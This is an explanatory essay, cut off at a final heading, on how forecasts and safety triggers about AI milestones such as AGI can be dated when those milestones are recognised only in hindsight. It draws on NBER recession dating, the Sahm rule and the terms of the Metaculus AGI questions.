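# Resolving forecasts about AI milestones that are recognized only in hindsight

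## What does it mean to recognize a milestone only in hindsight?

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides in which month each US recession began. Since 1980 it has announced each date four to twelve months later, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, suggested that future observers might look back on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In both cases, somebody has to date an event that the people living through it cannot date with confidence. Economists mostly accept the committee's decisions, but AI has no such body. Forecasting sites, company safety rules, contracts and laws already depend on dates of this kind.

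A milestone is an event or level of AI capability that a forecast, contract or rule treats as having a date. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition or on a test for AGI.

### Occurrence, recognition and action

The occurrence date is the date an AI system reached the milestone. The recognition date is the date the responsible body or informed observers accept that it did. The recognition lag is the time between the two dates.

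Economists have worried about this lag for decades. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes Milton Friedman on three delays: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Friedman's list adds a further date, the date of action, which can fall long after recognition. *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a Lumen Learning teaching text, gives the example of a tax cut meant to end the recession of 1960. John F. Kennedy recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession had ended.

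In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model that can give a novice real help in building a biological weapon, and the company's own rules require stronger safeguards for any model with that ability.

| When (invented) | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | The model finishes training. It has the ability, and nobody knows. | Occurrence date |
| 10 March to 2 August 2027 | Staff use the model while biologists design and run trials with volunteers. | Recognition lag: 145 days |
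| 2 August 2027 | The company's safety board accepts the trial results. | Recognition date |
| 1 November 2027 | Tighter security and new filters go live. | Action date |

The action comes 91 days after recognition, so the model runs without the required safeguards for 236 days. On 2 August the board may also record 10 March as the day the model crossed the line. Recording a past occurrence date like this is called backdating, and the NBER committee does it for recessions.

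### Why recognition comes late

Sometimes the fact already exists but the data have not come in. Government statisticians publish their first estimate of economic output about a month after a quarter ends, and then revise it. As Lumen Learning notes, the first figures for the third quarter of 1990 showed the US economy growing, and revised figures did not show until months later that a recession had begun. Similarly, a week after Astra's release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found that testers had not yet measured some of the proposed abilities on Astra at all. OpenAI had meanwhile disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid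 flow. Outsiders therefore had no way of finding out on the day of Astra's launch what the best AI could do.

Data can also be in plain view before anyone knows how to interpret them. *What did Danto show?*, a philosophy paper on historical knowledge, describes how Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and missed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left around him. He understood what they were only years later. Old test records of AI models could hold similar evidence of abilities that nobody had yet thought to look for.

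More data do not help to date a milestone when the concept itself has no sharp boundary. Philosophers' standard example is the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet applying that rule repeatedly leads to calling a single grain a heap. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) sets out this paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline cases that better means of inquiry could settle from absolute ones, which no inquiry can. AGI is vague in this way because "most cognitive work" does not specify a number of tasks. Models improve release by release, and no single release has to be the one that crosses the threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one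 before it or the next one. A cautious judge will wait until the case is well past the boundary, so recognition comes later than other dates that somebody could have defended. The milestone may then have occurred over months or years, and choosing any single day in that period would be a convention.

Other events matter only because of what follows them. The philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything the moment it happens. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could yet know that the war would last thirty years. *What did Danto show?* pairs this example with Daniel Dennett's remark that biologists cannot tell whether a split in a population has started a new species until many generations have passed. In both cases, gathering more facts at the time would not help, because the missing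 facts lie in the future.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is an example from AI. OpenAI had already trained a stronger model, GPT-4, and had been paying some 200 people to test the chatbot. According to Brockman's account in Stratechery, the company released it as a "low-key research preview", largely to get its serving infrastructure ready for GPT-4. A perfect chronicler at the time would have recorded a minor product release. People now describe the launch as the start of mass use of AI chatbots, but that description became true only through what happened in the following months.

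These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Faster and better testing shortens a wait for data. It does not help with the heap, where somebody has to stipulate a number of grains, and it would not have helped with ChatGPT.

### How a forecasting question works

Forecasting sites try to prevent as much of this trouble as they can through the way questions are written. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, call resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled, the backbone of any question. The guidelines ask question writers to define their terms, name a reliable source of data and say what happens if that source disappears. They also borrow the Clairvoyance Test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant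 could say definitively whether its criteria came true. They list "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one of the questions that struggle with the test. The test catches only concepts that lack a clear boundary. A question can pass it and still leave ordinary people waiting years for data or consequences that a clairvoyant would not have to wait for.

Once moderators approve a question, it opens, and forecasters enter probabilities that they can revise until the closing date. The site also lists a resolution date, which is often only a guess at when the answer will be known. An adjudicator resolves the question, or officially settles it, by deciding whether events met the criteria. The adjudicator may be a person, a committee, a vote or a program; on Metaculus it is normally the site's administrators. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as yes, no, ambiguous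 or annulled. They use "ambiguous" when the state of the world is unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and "annulled" when the state of the world is clear enough but the question is unclear. An AGI question could plausibly be resolved as ambiguous if the decisive test results never came out, or annulled if everybody knew what the model could do but the criteria didn't determine whether it qualified.

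When a question asks when something will happen, its wording decides which date counts. A question about the first human landing on Mars is backdated to the day of the landing, even if Metaculus awards the points later, when the evidence is conclusive. A question about when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency resolved to 23 July 2022, the day of the declaration, regardless of when the outbreak began. There was no recognition lag because the declaration was itself the event. "When will a company announce AGI?" is easy to resolve for the same reason. "When will AGI exist?" is more like the Mars question, but people haven't agreed on what counts as AGI.

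Metaculus scores each forecaster after a question resolves. In one of its worked examples, a five-day question resolves yes. A forecaster who held 80 percent throughout gets 70 points against a fixed baseline, one who held 60 percent for three days and then withdrew gets 15, and one who said 20 percent loses points. Nobody gets a score on an ambiguous or annulled question, so a forecaster with a sound view of AGI can wait years for a resolution and get no credit.

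Metaculus, a points platform, asks people directly for probabilities and combines them, giving recent forecasts more weight. A bad forecast hurts only the forecaster's standing, though some tournaments pay cash prizes. Play-money sites are markets where people use a virtual currency to buy and sell shares in an outcome. Real-money markets work the same way but use cash. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, for example, is a market on what the AI company Anthropic will be worth when it first sells shares to the public. At one point, a "yes" on a value between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a "no" cost 37.3 cents, while the site displayed a chance of about 66 percent. A share pays a dollar if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so the buyer of that "yes" stood to gain 31.7 cents or lose 68.3. Trading across the whole market had reached about $319,000. Because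 payouts depend on how the question is worded, a disputed resolution can cost traders money, and a late one ties up their cash.

### Three milestones that are hard to date

The term AGI is vague, and people define it differently. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, would not count even today's models, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should learn far more from far less reading. Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two scales, how broad a system's abilities are and how strong they are. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.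 Anyone who wants to date AGI's arrival has to choose a point on each scale first.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect, usually a change in society or economic growth on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but it guarantees a wait, because the effect has to happen and statisticians then have to measure it and revise their figures. It also leaves open which date counts, because the system that causes the change may appear years before the growth does, and at release it would look like any other new product.

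A dangerous capability level is a level of ability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, at which a company or a law demands stronger safeguards. It looks like the most tractable of the three because testers can examine a model for one specific ability. But they find the ability only when they test for it, and a test can miss a skill the model has. It is also unclear how much help counts as "real help". Brockman told Stratechery that "we are clearly there now" on AI's skill at breaking into computer systems, and in the same answer allowed that the right time for a full defensive effort might have been a couple of months earlier.

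### Forecasts and triggers

A trigger is a condition that obliges a company or government to act once events meet it. Siegler notes that a trigger tied to AGI in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft no longer applies. A trigger and a forecasting question can share the same wording, but lateness affects them differently. Suppose that forecasters had been predicting when the invented model above would appear, and that the adjudicator settles the question in August and backdates the answer to 10 March. The forecasters get their scores late, but the scores are correct. Safeguards that depend on a trigger with the same wording would also start late, and backdating cannot undo that delay. Brockman conceded to Stratechery that defenders of computer systems had already lost time while models grew more capable.

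Lumen Learning points out that automatic stabilizers in economic policy, such as unemployment benefits that rise as people lose their jobs, avoid the recognition lag because they start working without anyone having to declare a recession. The nearest thing in AI is a trigger based on a measurable proxy for the danger, such as the computing power used to train a model or its score on a benchmark. The people who write a trigger can also add a safety margin by setting it below the dangerous level, so that it fires before a model gets there. Either choice can lead to a false alarm, where a company declares a milestone that no model has reached and pays for safeguards it did not yet need, or to a miss, where it fails to declare one that a model has reached. The invented company was missing a milestone in this way every day from 10 March to 2 August.

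## How are recessions dated, and what does waiting buy?

The NBER committee, which has dated US recessions since 1978, deliberately waits before announcing them to avoid having to retract a date. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) quotes the committee's 2008 explanation that members don't announce the start of a recession until activity has fallen far enough to count as one even if it starts rising again immediately.

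### How the committee decides

The NBER's president consults the committee's chair and the NBER's board, then appoints members who specialize in macroeconomics and business cycles. Robert Hall chaired the committee for its first 46 years, and Valerie Ramey took over in 2024. The US government doesn't publish its own list of recession dates.

The committee dates a recession by identifying a peak, the month in which economic activity is highest before a significant decline, and a trough, the month in which it bottoms out. The recession runs from the month after the peak through the trough. To find these months, the committee uses six monthly series: personal income without government transfers, employment as employers report it, employment as households report it, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything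 the economy produces, is published only quarterly, so the committee uses it mainly for a separate list of quarterly dates.

NBER has no formula for combining the six measures. It judges a downturn by three criteria: depth, diffusion (how widely the decline spreads across the economy) and duration. A downturn has to meet each to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak result on another.

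The recession that followed the peak of February 2020 shows how much room the committee has for judgment. It lasted two months, although the NBER's traditional definition requires a decline lasting "more than a few months". The committee counted it because the decline was so deep and widespread. The committee also changed which data it relied on. The monthly employment surveys cover the week or pay period that includes the 12th, and in March 2020 employment seems to have collapsed after that. The committee therefore looked at unemployment insurance claims, which it normally gives little weight, and found unprecedented numbers in the weeks ending 21 and 28 March. A formula written in 2019 would probably have left those claims out.

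The announcement still didn't come until 8 June. Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist and former member of the committee, wrote that month that everybody already knew about the recession, and that the statistics showed the same thing as "looking out the window".

### Forty years of lags

The NBER lists its announcement dates for every turning point since 1980. The last column below comes from comparing the date the committee announced each recession's start with the month the recession ended.

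| Peak | Start announced | Lag (months) | Trough | End announced | Lag (months) | State of the recession when its start was announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 | One month left |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 | Ten months left |
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 | Over |
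| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 | In its last month |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 | Six months left |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 | Over |

On average, the committee announced peaks 7.3 months after they occurred and troughs 15.2 months after. (Michaillat gives 6.3 months for the same peaks, counting from the first month of the recession instead of the peak.) Two of the six recessions had ended before the committee announced that they had started, and the 2001 recession was in its final month. The committee did not confirm the end of the 1980 recession until July 1981, the month of the next recession's peak.

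The committee's announcements come too late to guide economic policy. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008), published two weeks after the committee dated the start of the Great Recession, explained to lawmakers that researchers may not mind the delay, but policymakers who want to soften a recession have to act before it is official. It added that people often have little doubt about a recession well before the announcement. The committee can take its time partly because others are free to act without it.

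Waiting makes the dates less likely to be revised. Since 1978, the committee has not changed any date it announced. NBER researchers did revise dates in earlier decades, and a 1975 review moved three peaks by one month each and one trough by three months.

The growth figure for the third quarter of 1990, which at first did not show a recession, was revised for decades. Money and Banking traces it from plus 1.8 percent to minus 1.6 percent two years later and, after eight more revisions, to plus 0.3 percent by 2018. A committee that relied on that figure would have had reason to reconsider its decision several times.

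The unbroken record is somewhat weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, though, because dates that nobody re-examines will not change even if they are wrong. Romer and Romer (2019), who were both on the committee when they wrote *NBER Business Cycle Dating*, pointed out that the NBER had not seriously considered revising its dates in more than 40 years.

### Two falling quarters

Newspapers often use a simpler test, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, and by Frankel's account most other countries do too. Anyone can apply it, and it doesn't depend on the judgment of unelected professors. But it saves little time. The Congressional Research Service calculated that someone using the rule to identify a recession that began in January would have to wait until August for the second-quarter figures. The committee's average lag is about the same.

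The rule's result can also change when GDP figures are revised, as it did for the 2001 recession. Michaillat cites the economist James Hamilton, who found that the GDP figures available in January 2002 did not clearly show a recession. By the end of that year, revised figures showed GDP falling in three successive quarters of 2001. Later revisions removed that run, and NBER now gives 2001 as an example of a recession without two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. A forecasting question about 2001 that used the rule could have resolved as no in early 2002, yes at the end of that year and no again some years later. The committee announced its date in November 2001 and never changed it.

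In 2022 the rule erred in the other direction. The government reported that GDP had fallen in both of the first two quarters, and some commentators declared a recession. Three days before the second figure came out, Frankel (2022), in *Is the U.S. in Recession?*, had told readers to expect headlines announcing a recession, and not to be surprised if they heard the opposite two months later. The reversal came after 26 months, in September 2024, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP, revised the second quarter of 2022 to growth at an annual rate of 0.3 percent. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the supposed recession a "statistical illusion".

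Frankel (2024), in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022*, argued that the revision vindicated the committee, which had not declared a recession. The better part of the argument is that employment and industrial production were still growing in 2022, and an economy that is adding jobs at a good pace is probably not in a recession even if GDP dips slightly. The committee's reasons would have been just as good if the revision had gone the other way, as it easily could have.

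The committee publishes a statement for each turning point it identifies. It identified none in 2022, so people who wanted an answer that year had to infer a "no" from its silence, without knowing how long they had to wait before drawing that conclusion.

### Criticism from two members

Romer and Romer accept that a single arbiter is useful. It prevents confusion and stops people from picking dates that suit their own agendas. They are less happy with how the NBER has chosen its dates.

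One complaint is that the criteria have kept changing. In 1929, NBER researchers hurriedly set the recession dates up to 1927, using written accounts of business conditions and a few indexes with the long-run trend removed. Into the 1970s, their successors looked at unemployment and some series that weren't adjusted for inflation. The modern committee uses neither to pick its dates. The NBER's table of recessions since 1854 therefore combines dates that different people set using different methods.

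The definition is also vague about how large a "significant" decline is, what counts as "economic activity" and how many months are "more than a few". Romer and Romer would like the NBER to publish approximate numbers for how far and how fast the main series normally have to move, and for how much weight each one gets. They would keep some judgment for odd cases, such as when a terrorist attack or extreme weather distorts the figures for a month.

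Their largest proposal is to redefine a recession as a large and rapid rise in economic slack, the gap between what an economy can normally produce and what it is producing, which shows up as idle workers and machines. This would identify almost the same recessions in the postwar United States, but it would make a difference in Japan, where normal growth is so slow that small dips make it negative. Falling output would suggest four possible recessions there between 2012 and 2018, yet unemployment fell steadily throughout.

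Romer and Romer think the change to a definition based on slack might also remove the 1945 recession from the US list. GDP fell by 12.3 percent from 1945 to 1946 as the country stopped producing for the war. But unemployment rose only from 1.1 to 4.0 percent over the year from early 1945, partly because many women left the labor force, some unwillingly.

To check whether recessions are more than a convention, they used a statistical model that Hamilton introduced in 1989. The model assumes that in each quarter the economy is in one of two states. Each state has its own average growth rate, and actual growth varies randomly around that average. At the end of every quarter, the economy has a fixed probability of switching to the other state. The model doesn't require either state to be rare or to have negative growth. The software finds the values that best fit the data.

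Fitted to US growth from 1947 to 2019, the model produced one state with average growth of 3.9 percent a year and another with average growth of minus 1.6 percent. The economy spent 14 percent of its time in the bad state and stayed there for 3.3 quarters on average. These figures imply a chance of about 30 percent of leaving the bad state in any quarter, and good spells that last around five years. The bad quarters closely matched the NBER's recessions, so someone with no concept of a recession could have discovered them from the growth figures alone.

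The disagreements were mostly about when recessions began and ended. When Romer and Romer ran the model on two measures of slack, it gave only a 21 percent probability that the economy was in recession in the first quarter of 2008, and 43 percent for the second. The committee counts both quarters as part of a recession. But Romer and Romer doubted that a review of the dates since 1948 would add or remove any recession.

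The model also benefits from hindsight, since its estimate for each quarter uses all the later data. Such models have performed poorly in real time. Michaillat recounts that two of them signaled the Great Recession in January 2009, a month after the committee announced it.

### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed in 2019 that the government automatically send money to households at the start of a recession. The payments, described in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a chapter in a book from the think tank Brookings, would total 0.7 percent of GDP in the first year. The law would need a trigger that came early enough to act on and that officials could check without an argument.

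The rule uses only the national unemployment rate:

Sahm indicator = average rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

The indicator signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest three-month average of the past year. Suppose unemployment is 4.1, 4.3 and 4.5 percent in three successive months, an average of 4.3. If the lowest three-month average of the past year was 3.7, the indicator is 0.6 and the payments go out. Averaging over three months keeps a single unusual reading from triggering the payments. Comparing the rate with its own recent low accounts for changes in normal unemployment over the decades.

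Sahm tested the rule on the figures that officials had at the time. It would have activated in April 1980, November 1981, November 1990, June 2001 and April 2008, two to eight months before the committee's announcements. The longest lead, eight months, came in 2008, the worst of these recessions. The unemployment rate is useful for an early signal because statisticians publish it within days of the month's end and barely revise it.

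The threshold has no theoretical basis. In *An Interview With Claudia Sahm* (Krugman, 2025), Sahm calls it an empirical pattern with "nothing magical" about it and says it might not apply in countries with other safety nets. In *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), Michaillat and Saez explain that 0.5 is the lowest value that would have produced no false alarms between 1960 and 2022, and that the rule breaks down before 1960. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) applied the same threshold to Japan, where it detected only 4 of 11 recessions.

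On 2 August 2024, a weak US jobs report triggered the Sahm rule's recession signal. The official series, Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, rose from 0.43 in June to 0.53 in July. Days earlier, Sahm, who invented the indicator, had warned investors against using it to forecast an imminent recession, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Wall Street is worrying about the ‘Sahm Rule,’ which predicts recessions*. After the signal, Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, quoted Sahm as saying that "this time really could be different".

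Part of the signal came from rounding. The official series rounds unemployment rates to one decimal place, and Michaillat and Saez calculated that with unrounded rates the July figure was 0.49, just short of the threshold. The unrounded figure reached 0.54 in August, so the rule would have been triggered a month later anyway. Their own indicator, which also uses job vacancies, happened to be 0.54 that month too. They treat a recession as possible above 0.3 and certain at 0.8, which put the probability at (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), or 48 percent.

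No recession followed. In April 2025 Sahm told Krugman that the rule had just barely crossed its threshold, and that a burst of immigration can raise unemployment when nothing is wrong with the economy. Macaluso (2026), in *Business Cycles*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found that unemployment had risen from 3.4 to 4.4 percent over 33 months, the longest such rise on record without a recession. Macaluso left open whether a slow downturn might still be under way. The indicator has since fallen back, to 0.00 in mid-November 2026, with unemployment at 4.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026). The NBER's list still has no peak after February 2020. The committee has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak, and more than two years have passed since the rule gave its signal, so it is safe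 to call the signal a false alarm.

Better rules can narrow the gap with the committee, but they can still give false alarms. Michaillat built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancy data, of which only 1,028 could be turned into a rule that made no mistakes between 1929 and 2025. He then tested an algorithm on the period from 1978 onward, having it choose its rule at each stage using only data from earlier years. On average, the algorithm signaled a recession with certainty 4.8 months after the start, compared with 6.3 months for the committee. It detected all six recessions but also misidentified the slowdown of 2023–24 as a seventh. The rule behind that false alarm had been in use since 1995 and had detected three recessions before the committee did. At a similar level of confidence, waiting for the committee therefore took about a month and a half longer and avoided one false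 alarm in more than four decades.

### What AI lacks

Recession dating works as well as it does because of conditions that took a long time to develop, the first of which is official data. Government agencies measure employment and output on a fixed schedule, even when the results are embarrassing, and publish their revisions. These data can still have gaps, and Sahm's series has no reading for October 2025. By contrast, no statistical agency publishes a monthly measure of what AI systems can do, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that build them.

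Past cases matter just as much. The NBER lists 34 recessions since 1854, so the committee can compare a new downturn with earlier ones, and economists can test a threshold before anyone relies on it. Even with that history, the Sahm rule failed in Japan and gave a false signal in the United States in 2024. AGI would arrive only once, so there would be no earlier cases for calibrating a threshold. Calibration is somewhat easier for dangerous capability levels, because several companies' models may cross the same level one after another. Testers could learn from the early cases, though perhaps only after some harm.

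Economists also largely agree on what they are dating. Romer and Romer would change the definition of a recession, but nearly all the postwar dates would move by no more than a quarter or two. In contrast, researchers' definitions of AGI put its arrival years apart. Hamilton's model found two distinct states in the growth figures on its own, but nobody has shown that measurements of AI ability divide as clearly into before and after a milestone.

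The NBER's standing also matters, because no law made it the judge of recessions. It published its first dates in 1929, and the Commerce Department began printing them in 1961 without endorsing them. By the time the NBER formed its dating committee in 1978, people had been using its dates for decades, and it had a reputation for expertise and for staying out of party politics. A new committee for AI could quickly copy the procedure, but companies, governments and forecasters would have no particular reason to accept its first ruling.

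## Why do written tests for AGI fail to settle the question?

Forecasters had no committee to decide when AGI had arrived, so they wrote tests in advance and hoped that anyone could tell when an AI system had passed. The best-known attempts are two Metaculus questions, one about a "weakly general" AI system and one about a "general" one. Both were still open in the second half of 2026, with median forecasts of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one.

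By then AI models had done things that look much harder than the tests. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) mentions AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems within weeks, and OpenAI had disclosed its unreleased model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Yet the weakly general question seems to have remained unresolved mainly because no language model had finished an Atari game from 1984.

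### The terms

Anthony (2020) opened the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, to forecasters on 18 January 2020. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives its original terms in full. The general question followed in August. A copy on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces an older version of that question's terms.

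| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | At least 90 percent on a robust Winograd test | At least 90 percent on average on the MMLU benchmark, and at least 75 percent in every subject |
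| Technical skill | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90 percent of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark right on the first try |
| Action | Learn Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

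In a Turing test, human judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a Winograd test, the machine has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and APPS is a collection of programming problems.

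One "unified" system has to meet all four conditions. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. A developer therefore can't qualify by combining four specialist programs, and the question can't resolve until the last condition is met. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a given model meets each condition, and who treats the four as independent, should be only about 66 percent (0.9⁴) sure that it meets them all.

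A direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to resolve the question, and a panel of three votes if people disagree.

### One Atari game short

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four weak conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT. The terms require a single model to meet all the conditions, although a newer model can presumably do whatever its predecessors could.

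*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike the SAT, it has a human judge who can change the questions after noticing a weakness. In the best-known result for GPT-4.5, from five-minute text chats run by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, judges took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. It is unclear whether that test is "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Traders discussing Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* couldn't agree on the Turing test either. One thought passing would be trivial, while another pointed out that a very capable system may be bad at playing a human. Commercial chatbots have an extra handicap, because a judge can ask for instructions for a chemical weapon and the refusal reveals the machine. Somebody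 would have to build a version that passes for a person, and companies selling chatbots have little reason to.

Mollick seems generous in crediting GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test. OpenAI reported that the model scored below 80 percent on WinoGrande, the harder data set that the terms give as an example. Current models have very likely passed 90 percent, so the error probably doesn't affect the final answer, though it would affect the date if this were the last condition to be met.

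Models could reach the required SAT score years ago, but the test also allowed no more than ten SAT exams in their training data. Companies train models on huge amounts of web text, which includes many SAT questions, and they rarely disclose exactly what they used. A trader on Manifold remarked that nobody would bother to remove those questions from a training run just to satisfy Metaculus. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still fail, or at least leave everyone unable to say whether it had passed. Metaculus also had trouble with a separate, simpler question, *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, which in December 2024 was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution, with the community forecast at 70 percent.

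The last test is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer works through an underground maze full of traps. Researchers liked it as a test because a program pressing buttons at random almost never earns a reward. Specialist programs mastered it long ago. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reports an agent that scored 74,500 after learning from one human game, and NVIDIA's *Retracing AI's Steps* describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that beat the human world record. Neither program counts as unified, because neither could also take the SAT.

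General models have the opposite problem. In notes on GPT-4, Matuschak was fairly confident that a specially tuned version could meet the other three conditions, but thought the model was much too slow to play in real time. The terms may not require that speed, since they limit learning to "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which reads more naturally as a limit on practice than as a requirement for quick reactions.

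In September 2026, an enthusiast had Astra play Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, and the model finished it without a walkthrough. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the game froze while the model processed its next move, and that extra software passed its button presses to the game. The run produced about 24 hours of footage, involved 3,300 actions by the software and cost less than $600. If the same arrangement worked on Montezuma's Revenge, a lenient adjudicator would accept it, since 24 hours is well under the 100-hour limit. A strict one could object that freezing the game is not part of the "standard controls" that the terms require.

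If Mollick's count is roughly right, the median of September 2027 mostly forecasts when somebody will get a general model through one old game in a way that Metaculus accepts, and report it. That is worth forecasting, but most people who quote the number as a date for weak AGI have something else in mind.

### A model car and two old benchmarks

The general question is plainly tougher in one respect, because it requires a machine that can assemble a model Ferrari, and nothing in ordinary language-model research leads to one. The terms allow for "appropriate actuators", so the AI developer can borrow someone else's robot arms, and one successful assembly, or something sufficiently similar, is enough. But a robotics company still has to want to do it. A system that could do every office job in the world but had never worked a robot arm would leave this question open.

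The two-hour Turing test has much the same weakness. Judges must ask difficult questions designed to unmask the machine, and they can send pictures and sound. The AI must pass "reliably", but one demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test is well designed. Organizing this properly would take a lot of skilled people's time, and a company can impress customers in cheaper ways.

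The MMLU criterion is easier to check, since OpenAI and Google had both reported averages above 90 percent by the end of 2024. Recent APPS scores are hard to find because AI companies have mostly moved on to harder programming tests. A model that solves those would presumably do well on APPS too, but the written criteria were meant to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Passing all four tests might also show less than people expect. Each task is short, so a model could do them all and still be unable to carry a project through several months of setbacks, as much professional work requires. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets traders bet on whether the market's creator will feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76 percent for "too weak", though with only seven traders that is closer to an informal poll than a forecast. For people who care about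 knowledge work, the general question could therefore resolve too early, if a system that can't do such work passes the tests, or too late, if the car task alone delays resolution.

### Terms that change while people forecast

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened for forecasting on 23 August 2020. Its terms cite MMLU, released that September, and APPS, released in 2021, and they describe the car as a kit from about 2021. Someone must therefore have revised the terms after forecasting began.

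The MMLU rule also changed. The Manifold copy still has the older version, which requires at least 75 percent in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which preserves the terms as of February 2026, requires only a 90 percent average. A model that averages 92 percent but gets 70 percent in one subject would fail under the Manifold wording and pass under the Metaculus wording, even though the Manifold market is supposed to follow the Metaculus question exactly.

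Dropping the minimum was defensible. Researchers who rechecked MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore have scored below 75 percent and failed the criterion because of mistakes in the answer key.

The limit of ten SAT exams was also removed from the weak question. That was probably sensible too, since outsiders couldn't check it. But each repair changes what the existing forecasts are about. Someone who predicted a late date because no company would ever meet the limit had read the terms carefully and correctly, but lost that advantage when the limit was removed. Keeping a bad condition would also have been unfair, to everyone who wanted to learn something from the answer.

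The changes also make movements in the forecast harder to interpret. The median for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, April 2033 in February 2026, and November 2030 later in 2026. News about AI probably explains most of this movement, but some of it may reflect new forecasters joining or existing ones reading the detailed resolution criteria for the first time. We can't separate these causes using the median alone.

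When a trader set up the Manifold market on weak AGI, the median forecast for the weak question was 18 October 2025. In October 2025, the median was 17 October 2027. AI had continued to advance in the meantime, but the forecasters had been too optimistic about how soon it would pass these particular tests, or about whether anyone would run them.

### Which day counts

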